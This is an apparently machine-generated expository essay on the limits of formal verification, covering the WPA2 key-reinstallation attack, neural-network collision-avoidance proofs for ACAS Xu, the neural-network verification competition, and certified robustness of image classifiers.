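WPA2 encrypts data by turning a key k and a nonce n into a stream of bits, s(k, n), and combining it with the message m:

c = m ⊕ s(k, n)

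The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The nonce is a counter that goes up by one with every packet. If the counter ever goes back while the key stays the same, the computer encrypts two messages with the same stream, and the stream cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a routine network message, can then calculate m₂ without knowing the key.

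The client, such as a phone, and the access point, such as a home router, agree on the key in a four-way handshake. They already share a secret, which may come from the Wi-Fi password.

1. The access point sends the client a random nonce.
2. The client picks its own random nonce, calculates the session key from the shared secret and both nonces, and sends its nonce back.
3. The access point calculates the same key and sends a message that shows it has done so. This message also contains a second key for broadcasts to the whole group.
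4. The client installs the keys, sets the packet counter for the session key to zero and sends a confirmation. The access point then installs the session key too.

Two groups published proofs about the handshake in 2005. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, by He, Sundararajan and colleagues, proved each part of the Wi-Fi security standard separately and then combined the results. Its main conclusions about the handshake were that the session key stays secret and that the client and access point correctly identify each other. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i*, by Zhang, Ma and Moon, found that the handshake also met a stricter definition of security, designed for protocols that run alongside others.

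Wi-Fi can lose messages, so the standard lets the access point resend the third handshake message if no confirmation arrives. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that the client then reinstalls the same key and resets its nonce counter to zero. A nearby attacker only has to block the confirmation to make the client reuse nonces. The attacker can then decrypt and replay packets and, in some encryption modes, forge them. Radio noise can also cause the reinstallation without an attacker.

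Mathy Vanhoef was finishing another paper when he reread some OpenBSD code and found the problem. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice.

Some Linux and Android clients were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard suggested. When the third message arrived again, they installed the erased key, which was all zeros, and stopped using the key from the handshake, even though it was still secret.

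### True theorems and a missing rule

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack didn't contradict the proved properties. The attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side in the handshake. What nobody had proved was another prohibition, that a client never encrypts two different packets with the same key and nonce. If "used(k, n, m)" means that the client has encrypted packet m with key k and nonce n, the rule is that in every state of every run:

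used(k, n, m) ∧ used(k, n, m′) ⇒ m = m′

This is a safety property that can be stated in one line. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2017) noted that other researchers had proved WPA2's encryption methods secure, provided that nonces never repeat. The missing rule had therefore already been published as an assumption about whatever supplied the keys and nonces, but no proof about the handshake established it. In slides for a 2017 conference talk, Vanhoef likewise noted that researchers had proved the handshake and the encryption secure separately, but not in combination.

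*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, from the formal verification company Galois, argues that the attack doesn't invalidate the original proofs because they were never meant to cover the behaviour it exploits. On this view, a proof shows that one area is free of one kind of problem, so other people know where to look next. The problem arises when researchers describe their result as "we have proved this protocol secure".

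This defence is right about the secrecy of the session key, but it is too generous overall. Galois also maintained that the models in the earlier proofs matched the standard, as far as anyone knew. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, disagree. They give three reasons why He and colleagues could not have found the attack, each sufficient by itself:

- The proof didn't explicitly consider the properties of the encryption that uses the key.
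- The model had a sequence number for the group key but none of the other counters. He and colleagues stated that this number only ever increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard.
- The model treated each protocol as a straight line of messages and left out many of the repeats and returns to earlier states that the standard allows.

The second point means that at least one statement in the analysis was wrong about real devices. The third point means that adding the missing rule would not have been enough. In a model where the third message arrives only once, the client installs the key only once, so a proof that it never reinstalls a key succeeds vacuously, whatever the client would do with a repeated message. According to the abstract of He and colleagues' paper, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", and a reader could easily have thought that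 this included recovering from a lost confirmation.

### What the later proof had to add

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to the attack in 2017, and the standards body, the IEEE, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the pair bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's with new variants of the attack. Some of these exploited a sleep mode that lets a phone save power by ignoring group traffic. The rule "never reinstall a key" is easy to state but hard to enforce, because it requires finding every way a device can install a key, and the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages.

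Cremers and colleagues built a much larger model for Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks. The model's seven kinds of state machine cover the handshake, the distribution of group keys and sleep mode. Any number of devices can run any number of sessions, messages can repeat wherever the standard allows, and a message can wait in a queue while the key changes. The attacker can also learn the shared secrets of some other devices.

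Their most interesting addition was a rule that anyone who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce immediately learns the key. Real attackers usually gain less, so the rule is a conservative over-approximation. With it in the model, checking the existing requirement that the attacker never learns the key could now reveal the attack, so nobody had to think of adding a separate requirement against nonce reuse.

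The model reproduced the attacks when the countermeasures were left out. Once two of the countermeasures were included, Tamarin could prove that the keys stay secret and that the handshake identifies both sides correctly. The first forbids a client from resetting the nonce of a key that is currently installed, and the second makes the client delete the group key before going to sleep. The proof uses about 70 intermediate results and takes about two hours on an eight-core computer, with some human guidance. Nearly all of that time is spent proving two results about devices not reusing nonces, a property that earlier verification had neglected.

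Reinstalling the group key on the receiving side could let an attacker replay old broadcasts, and none of the properties that Cremers and colleagues proved rules this out. They neither found such an attack in their model nor proved that none exists. Their guarantees also depend on the shared secret staying secret, and WPA2 lets an attacker record a handshake and test guesses at the password later. Nor does a proof about the design cover faulty products, such as the Wi-Fi chips that kept encrypting and sending data after a client had been disconnected.

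### Did short prohibitions fail?

This history is evidence against the idea that short prohibitions are easy to get right. Specialists wrote the rules about the session key in a few lines, and nobody has found them to be false. The network was still insecure because the list of rules was incomplete. The WPA2 flaw went unnoticed for 12 years after the proofs, although much of the world used the protocol every day.

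The repairs offer some support for proving narrow properties. Lowe added a name, and the main WPA2 countermeasure adds a check before a client resets a nonce. Each missing condition fits in a sentence, and researchers could prove the repaired versions secure without specifying everything users want from a network. A word like "harm" is much harder to specify.

However, "easy to state once known" is a weak recommendation if engineers can learn the rule only from an attack. For WPA2, they could have found it beforehand by listing every assumption in the encryption proofs and asking which part of the system guaranteed it. The list would have included the condition that nonces never repeat, and nobody would have had a proof that the system met it. This method finds missing rules that connect one part of a system to another, but it doesn't help with a harm that appears in no proof.

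Green thought nobody had joined the two proofs because the number of cases grows exponentially as protocols get more complicated. A commenter on the post replied that combining the proofs isn't hard, and that requiring a proof of the protocol before approving it would have exposed the bug. The 2020 proof took two hours of computing, which supports the commenter. But it came 15 years after the first proofs, which suggests that building the right model was the difficult part.

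### Would a full specification have caught the flaws?

If the specification describes what each device should do with each message, full functional correctness would have made no difference to Needham and Schroeder's protocol, because Alice and Bob already behaved exactly as the protocol required. For WPA2, it would have guaranteed the flaw, because a client that matches the standard on every input accepts a repeated third message and reinstalls the key. Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows did not fully follow the standard. Green noted that they rejected the repeated message, which protected them from the simplest attack, though other variants affected both.

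A specification could instead describe the service users want, in which whatever Alice sends reaches only Bob and whatever Bob accepts as Alice's came from her. Such a specification would have ruled out both attacks, provided the model included dishonest participants, repeated messages and the effects of reusing a nonce. A stricter definition of security isn't enough if it covers only part of the system. The handshake met the stricter definition that Zhang, Ma and Moon used, but their result covered agreeing on a key, not what a device later does with it.

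"No outsider ever reads a packet" and "no outsider ever learns the key" are both prohibitions, and they are equally short. The first is the better rule because it covers what the user wants to protect rather than one means of protecting it. It is also harder to prove, because the proof has to cover the handshake, the counters, the encryption and every way they interact.

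## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA has been developing. Once a second, it issues an advisory, either "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3° per second.

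ACAS Xu is a good test case for comparing narrow and full verification targets on a single system because, unlike most AI systems, it has a full specification. The specification is a table that scores all five advisories in every situation. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table, then proved narrow properties of the networks, and later checked whether aircraft that followed the networks' advice could collide.

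### A table of 600 million scores

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table with seven inputs:

- ρ: the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- θ: the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ: the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int: the speeds of the two aircraft
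- τ: the time until they lose their vertical separation
- a_prev: the previous advisory

The designers divided each input into steps, which gave 120 million combinations, and calculated five scores for each. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary turns. The table of scores takes up more than 2 GB, which is too large for the certified computers on existing aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that estimates the scores and needs only 2.4 MB. A later version used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs and produces five scores, and the system gives the advisory with the best score.

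The table specifies the right answer for any input, since the system can round each value to the nearest step and look up the result. It contains no vague terms like "harm", and engineers can check a network against every entry by running it 120 million times. The networks don't match the table exactly. Julian and colleagues trained one with a method that heavily penalised changes to the best advisory, but when the table called for a turn, this network gave the same advisory only 90% to 94% of the time.

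In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The table's scores jump from one step to the next, and the network smooths out these jumps. Some of the network's departures from the full specification were therefore improvements. Perfect agreement with the table would not have guaranteed safety, because the table is only as good as the model of flight behind it. According to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), researchers had shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe.

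### Ten properties and how to prove them

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten narrow properties and tried to prove them for the 45 networks. In these networks, the lowest score is the best. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" (COC) is never the best advisory:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ score(COC) is not the lowest

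Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Property 2 is that if the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory:

ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score(COC) is not the highest

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit adds up numbers from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and then applies a function called ReLU:

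ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A unit is active if it passes its sum on unchanged, and inactive if it outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly check whether any input violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Fortunately, most combinations never need checking. Take a tiny network with an input x between −1 and 1, and the output

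y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by splitting on whether the first unit is active. If it is active, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Fixing the first unit's state also determines the second unit's state, so the proof needs two cases instead of four.

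Reluplex applies this idea to larger networks. It searches for an input that violates the property, using an extended version of simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems. During the search it temporarily lets some units have the wrong output and repairs them one by one. It splits the search into two cases only after it has repaired the same unit five times. If every case leads to a contradiction, no input violates the property. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units determined the state of all the others. They used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle have made a result wrong.

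| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the COC score stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2. Intruder distant and much slower: COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: COC is never the best | 42 | Held |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: COC is never the best | 42 | Held |
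| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation, after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9. Intruder nearby, after weak right: strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away: COC | 1 | Held |

The two failures had different explanations. Katz and colleagues reported that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The rule was too strict. Excusing a failure after seeing it is a little uncomfortable, but an unnecessary turn 55,000 feet from a slow intruder does no obvious harm. For property 8, the full specification, the table, helped to interpret the failure. The network disagreed with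 the table on that input, so the error was real, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 3 held for all 42 networks, but that is very little evidence of safety. The property covers encounters in which the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision, which researchers define as coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation. Property 4 is more useful because it covers encounters with between three and nine seconds left before the aircraft meet.

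### Why correct advice can still lead to a collision

Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and some way off, and a network alternates between strong left and strong right. Every advisory is to turn, so the network satisfies the rule that "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory. Either turn would avoid the intruder if the aircraft kept it up, but the alternating turns nearly cancel out. At 200 feet per second, the aircraft drifts about 10 feet sideways every two seconds, so after 20 seconds it has moved only about 100 of the 500 feet it needed to move.

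Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe properties like those in the Reluplex study as "sanity checks" that don't guarantee safety over time. They ran into this problem with a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They assumed that the pilot might follow an advisory up to three seconds old. If the intruder is slightly above, the system correctly advises descending, but the pilot may still be following an earlier advisory to climb and rise past the intruder. The system then correctly advises climbing, just as the pilot begins to descend. This made near collisions possible, and they ruled them out by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

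A closed-loop analysis covers the whole cycle in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network gives another advisory based on the new positions. It checks whether any such sequence ends in a near collision. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), nobody had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

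### Bak and Tran's search for collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to find such a proof. They gave the system ideal conditions: perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies in a straight line, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once. Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run it on them.
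2. Start from every possible near collision and calculate where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the later one.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no states are left for any near collision, the rounded system is safe. But the method usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the near collisions still happened.

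In the most worrying encounter, the intruder came from behind at 1,100 feet per second, almost ten times as fast as the aircraft with the collision avoidance system. The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the figures imply that the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. When the intruder was still about 54,500 feet away, the system advised a weak right turn. It kept the aircraft turning right for most of the next minute, through almost 90°, and steered it back into the intruder's path, where the two came within 254 feet of each other. In another encounter, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

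These networks had passed most of the ten property checks five years earlier. The proofs were correct, but none of the ten properties required the aircraft to stay apart. As with WPA2, the most important property was missing. It was an obvious one to include, since the system exists to prevent collisions, but it was hard to prove.

Such failures are rare. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude and found 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 90,000. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that any ACAS Xu system in service is unsafe. Developers usually judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system can do well on this measure even if it causes a few itself. If the only alternative is to fly without the system, requiring that near collisions never happen may be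 too strict.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only speeds around the speed of sound, which few drones can reach. They found another near collision at 964 feet per second. They also checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot danger zone between checks. The proof therefore shows that the aircraft are never too close at whole seconds, but not that they stay far enough apart in between. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

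### Proofs that two simpler systems are safe

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved safety for two simpler systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one that advises climbing or descending and another that advises turning. They worked forwards:

1. Divide all possible situations into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a neural-network verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in it.
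3. Assume the network might give any of those advisories, and calculate which cells the aircraft could reach a second later.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If it never includes a near collision, the system is safe for all time.

For the turning system, this conservative over-approximation required 14.8 billion queries to the verifier and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 feet, provided both aircraft flew exactly as the model predicted. Allowing the turning rates to vary even slightly made a near collision possible in the model. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert more readily. They could then prove safety with turning rates that varied by up to 0.2° per second, but the retrained networks issued more frequent alerts.

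In this work, narrow facts about single advisories were useful because they were steps in a proof about the whole flight.

### Is the whole system easier to specify?

Some researchers in formal methods recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system before that of its neural networks. For example, an emergency brake might use a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. To specify the network, engineers would have to define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like, which may be impossible. They could much more easily state that the car must keep a minimum distance from everything around it. They could then work out what the network has to get right for the car to do so, and ignore mistakes that never affect the braking.

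ACAS Xu supports this argument. Bak and Tran's definition of a near collision has only two conditions, ρ < 500 and τ = 0. It is shorter than property 3 and much closer to what people want. It also helped uncover dangerous encounters that the ten properties had missed, and it does not flag the harmless bias that violated property 2.

Requirements for the network can then follow from the rule about the whole system, so nobody has to guess which properties of the network matter. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* takes this approach with networks that advise climbing or descending. It starts from a set of permitted manoeuvres already proved safe for unlimited time and checks whether the network's advice stays within that set.

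But a short rule about the whole system requires a long list of environment assumptions. In Zave and Jackson's terms, R becomes simpler and E becomes larger. These are the main assumptions behind the two proofs of safe turning:

| Part of the model | Bak and Tran's restricted proof | Julian and Kochenderfer's retrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Follows advisories at once and exactly | Follows them at once, within 0.2° per second |
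| Sensors | Perfect | Perfect |
| Intruder | One aircraft, flying straight at a constant speed | One aircraft, turning by at most 0.2° per second |
| Intruder's speed | Up to 1,200 feet per second | 185 feet per second |
| Own speed | 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | 200 feet per second |

The results depend heavily on these assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer prove safety when they allowed errors of up to 5% in the measured position, because the networks might then keep reversing their turns. They also could not prove it in initial tests with two equally fast aircraft. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu prototype safe in about a minute when they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, but the same networks can be unsafe when the model allows other speeds.

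Making the model more cautious doesn't solve this. If the model allows the intruder to move in any way, a faster intruder can chase the aircraft until they collide, whatever the advice. As with the pedestrians in Tempe, somebody has to decide which movements to exclude, and the world model in guaranteed safe AI requires the same kind of decision. Engineers could monitor the assumptions during the flight, for example by checking that the intruder is still flying straight. They would then know when the proof no longer applied, but the aircraft would still need to avoid the intruder.

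"No collision" is easier to state than correct advice, though not clearly easier to get right once its assumptions count as part of the specification. It is still the better requirement, because the questions it leaves open are about pilots, sensors and aircraft, which engineers can measure, rather than about which of a network's millions of possible responses matter.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

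Proving properties of neural networks has become much faster since Reluplex, which needed 50 hours to prove property 6 for a single network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of the ten properties and the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall in the competition, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

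The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems in 2025. In 2026 there were 24 regular and 6 extended sets. The winning tool settled about 94% of the problems in the regular sets.

The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. But size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. One set used vision transformers, which process images with the same kind of architecture as language models. Its organisers had shrunk the networks to at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers to make verification feasible. Another set deliberately included hard problems about image classifiers, and the best tool settled only 38 out of 60.

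Many of the properties state that a small change to an image doesn't change its classification. Others require an output to stay within a range, or to rise when an input rises. A few come closer to closed-loop verification by building the physics of a machine into the network. In one set of 12 problems, a network marks some states of a machine as safe, and the tools have to prove that the machine never leaves those states. This is an inductive invariant, like the one for the lift doors. The best tools settled all 12, and half of the invariants were false. The machines were simple, with two to six variables.

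Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In one case, the cause was largely a bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, users have to trust a large verifier instead of the tiny proof checker that Tegmark described.

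One set of problems in 2026 involved a small network that has to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is a machine, so that the chatbot can admit it. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The developers reworded each question in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The tools then had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Including similar problems about medical questions, there were 1,080 boxes, and the property failed for 662 of them. For the other 418, the proof covers every point in the box, but the language model could still place another rewording of the question outside it.

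## Image classifiers proved not to change their answer

Many problems in the verification competition require a proof that a small change to an image never alters the label a network gives it. Researchers call this property local robustness, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes robustness to such changes as the most studied property in neural-network verification.

An image classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and gives it a label such as "cat". It is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if for every image x′:

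‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change in any single pixel. The rule then forbids the classifier from changing its label when no pixel changes by more than ε.

One way to prove this is to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit in the network can take when every pixel varies by up to ε. Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever 2a − b is positive, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, and an image has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. With ε at 0.1, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.3, so 2a − b is at least 0.7 and the answer is always "cat". Researchers call such a proof a certificate for the image.

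### Why researchers chose this rule

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel an image. A full specification would rule out such errors, but defining a cat in pixels is as hard as defining a pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) adds that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need a neural network.

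Local robustness can be specified without defining what a cat is. Somebody labels one image, and the rule extends that label to all the images near it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to an earlier paper by Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow, also a co-author of the 2018 paper, intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

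A classifier that labels every image a cat satisfies the rule at any radius, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's label is correct and provably stays the same throughout the radius.

### How the rule can demand a wrong answer

Suppose an image is a single pixel, which people call dark below 0.50 and bright from 0.50 upwards. The test image has brightness 0.45, and ε is 0.10. To follow the rule, a classifier that correctly labels this image dark must also label everything from 0.35 to 0.55 dark, which is wrong from 0.50 to 0.55. A perfect classifier would switch to "bright" at 0.50 and break the rule.

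Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the general condition. Let O(x) be the label people would give to x, and let ⊥ mean that they see nothing they can label. For an image x whose true label is y, the smallest change that turns it into something else is:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

In the example, ε\*(0.45) is 0.05. When ε is at least ε\*(x), the rule is too strict, because a classifier that labels x correctly can satisfy it only by mislabeling another image within the radius.

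This is worse than the usual drawback of a strict rule. A lift whose doors can't open early wastes a few seconds, but a classifier has to give some label, so forbidding the right one leaves only wrong ones. A larger radius makes the rule cover more attacks, but it isn't always more cautious, because beyond ε\*(x) the rule also covers images that really do show something else.

Often no single radius is right. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple. They then altered the original photograph at random by the same total amount, measured by adding up the squared changes of all the pixels, and the random change was invisible. A radius large enough to cover the random change also requires the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

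### Digits that people read differently

To find out whether this happens with classifiers that researchers had proved robust, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. At the time it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved robustness at a large radius. They made their images as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as a 1, and choose a digit it could turn into, such as a 7.
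2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize the training images of 7s to find a close match.
3. Move each pixel of the original towards the match by at most ε.

They made 100 images this way at each radius, and one researcher also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

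The classifier under test came from another group, which had proved in 2019 that its certified accuracy was at least 87% at a radius of 0.4.

| Images | People agreed on a new digit | Certified classifier disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | Not reported |
| ε = 0.3, automated | 21% | Not reported |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% | Not reported |
| ε = 0.4, automated | 37% | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% | 88% |

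The proof was correct, and the classifier behaved accordingly, keeping the original label on 96% of the automated images at 0.4. But people no longer saw the original digits in those images.

The last row implies that a classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer within the radius on 88% of those 50 digits. Its certified accuracy could therefore be no more than about 12%, far below that of the classifier that misread the digits. Fifty digits is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

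Ordinary tests had not exposed the problem because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, and none are half-altered. A classifier can therefore do well by relying on crude cues. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but presumably not in handwriting generally.

All the networks trained for robustness that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than an ordinary network at matching people's new labels. Among the relabelled images that had been changed by up to 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label to 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size gave it to none.

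Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already described the underlying fault in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and also too invariant, meaning they ignore changes that do. On MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers could alter what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activity. So local robustness did not create excessive invariance, but it addresses only excessive sensitivity.

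Excessive invariance also occurs far beyond any usual radius. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small photographs until a separately trained network recognised only 49% of them, while the network under attack kept its original answer every time. Five people in a pilot study also did worse than the attacked network. Training for robustness did not help.

### Whether anyone attacks this way

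The rule might be worth some errors if it stopped attacks that people actually make. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and an illegal streamer of a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind the visible changes.

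Such changes fall well outside the radius, so the rule is too weak as well as too strict. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that nobody had fooled with changes inside a radius of 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. When they instead drew a random line across a digit, they typically needed about six attempts to fool it.

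*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) mentions sensor noise as another reason to want stability, and a camera's answer certainly shouldn't change with the noise. But random noise hardly ever turns one digit into another. The wrong answers come from requiring the same label for every possible change of that size, including changes that noise would almost never produce.

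### Smaller radii

With a smaller radius of 0.04, the rule about the dark pixel no longer requires any errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at a radius of 0.1 agreed with people about the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. But a rule with a radius of 0.1 doesn't apply to an image 0.3 away, so those errors came from the training rather than the rule.

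A better test of this reply is whether the radii researchers normally use are small enough. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most common radius is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked their best classifier at this radius on 10,000 test images and fooled it on 2,629. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those images, and the team concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original labels.

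In most of the 727, the object had become unrecognisable, so no label was clearly right. But in 39% of them, or about 280, the majority of people gave the same new label as the classifier. The standard rule therefore appears to require a wrong answer for nearly 3% of the test images. This figure is rough because the panel was only three colleagues, but the radius is clearly too large for some photographs.

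Reducing the radius further would make the proof cover fewer harmless changes. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it can change the brightness of individual pixels a great deal. An engineer could instead choose a separate radius for each image x, just below ε\*(x), the distance to the nearest image that shows something else. But knowing those distances is a large part of what the classifier was supposed to learn.

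### Distances closer to human perception

Researchers could also keep the rule and measure distance differently, so that the goldfinch is close to a blurred goldfinch and far from a pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance of this kind is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, two images of the same thing are always closer together than two images of different things, so one stored example of each class is enough to label every image, because the nearest example always has the right label. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance as 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

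A perfect distance would therefore amount to the full specification that local robustness was meant to avoid. An imperfect one can still be an improvement, but the best available distances come from neural networks that imitate human judgements of similarity, and researchers have found ways to fool all of those too.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a distance that depends on direction. Call a direction unsafe if going far enough that way changes what the image shows, and let g(x, u) be how far one can go from x in the unsafe direction u before that happens. The threat of a change δ is then:

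threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in direction u. For the pixel at 0.45, only brightening is unsafe and g is 0.05, so darkening it by any amount has no threat and brightening it to 0.50 has a threat of 1. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier is always robust to changes with a threat of up to 1, so the conflict disappears.

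But calculating g requires the true labels of all possible images. The practical version instead uses half the distance to the nearest training image from another class as its estimate. If the nearest bright training image is at 0.70, half the distance from 0.45 is 0.125, so the rule covers everything up to 0.575 and again requires wrong answers, this time from 0.50 to 0.575. In tests on ImageNet, the method was still much better than ordinary pixel distance at telling noise and blur from changes that replaced the object.

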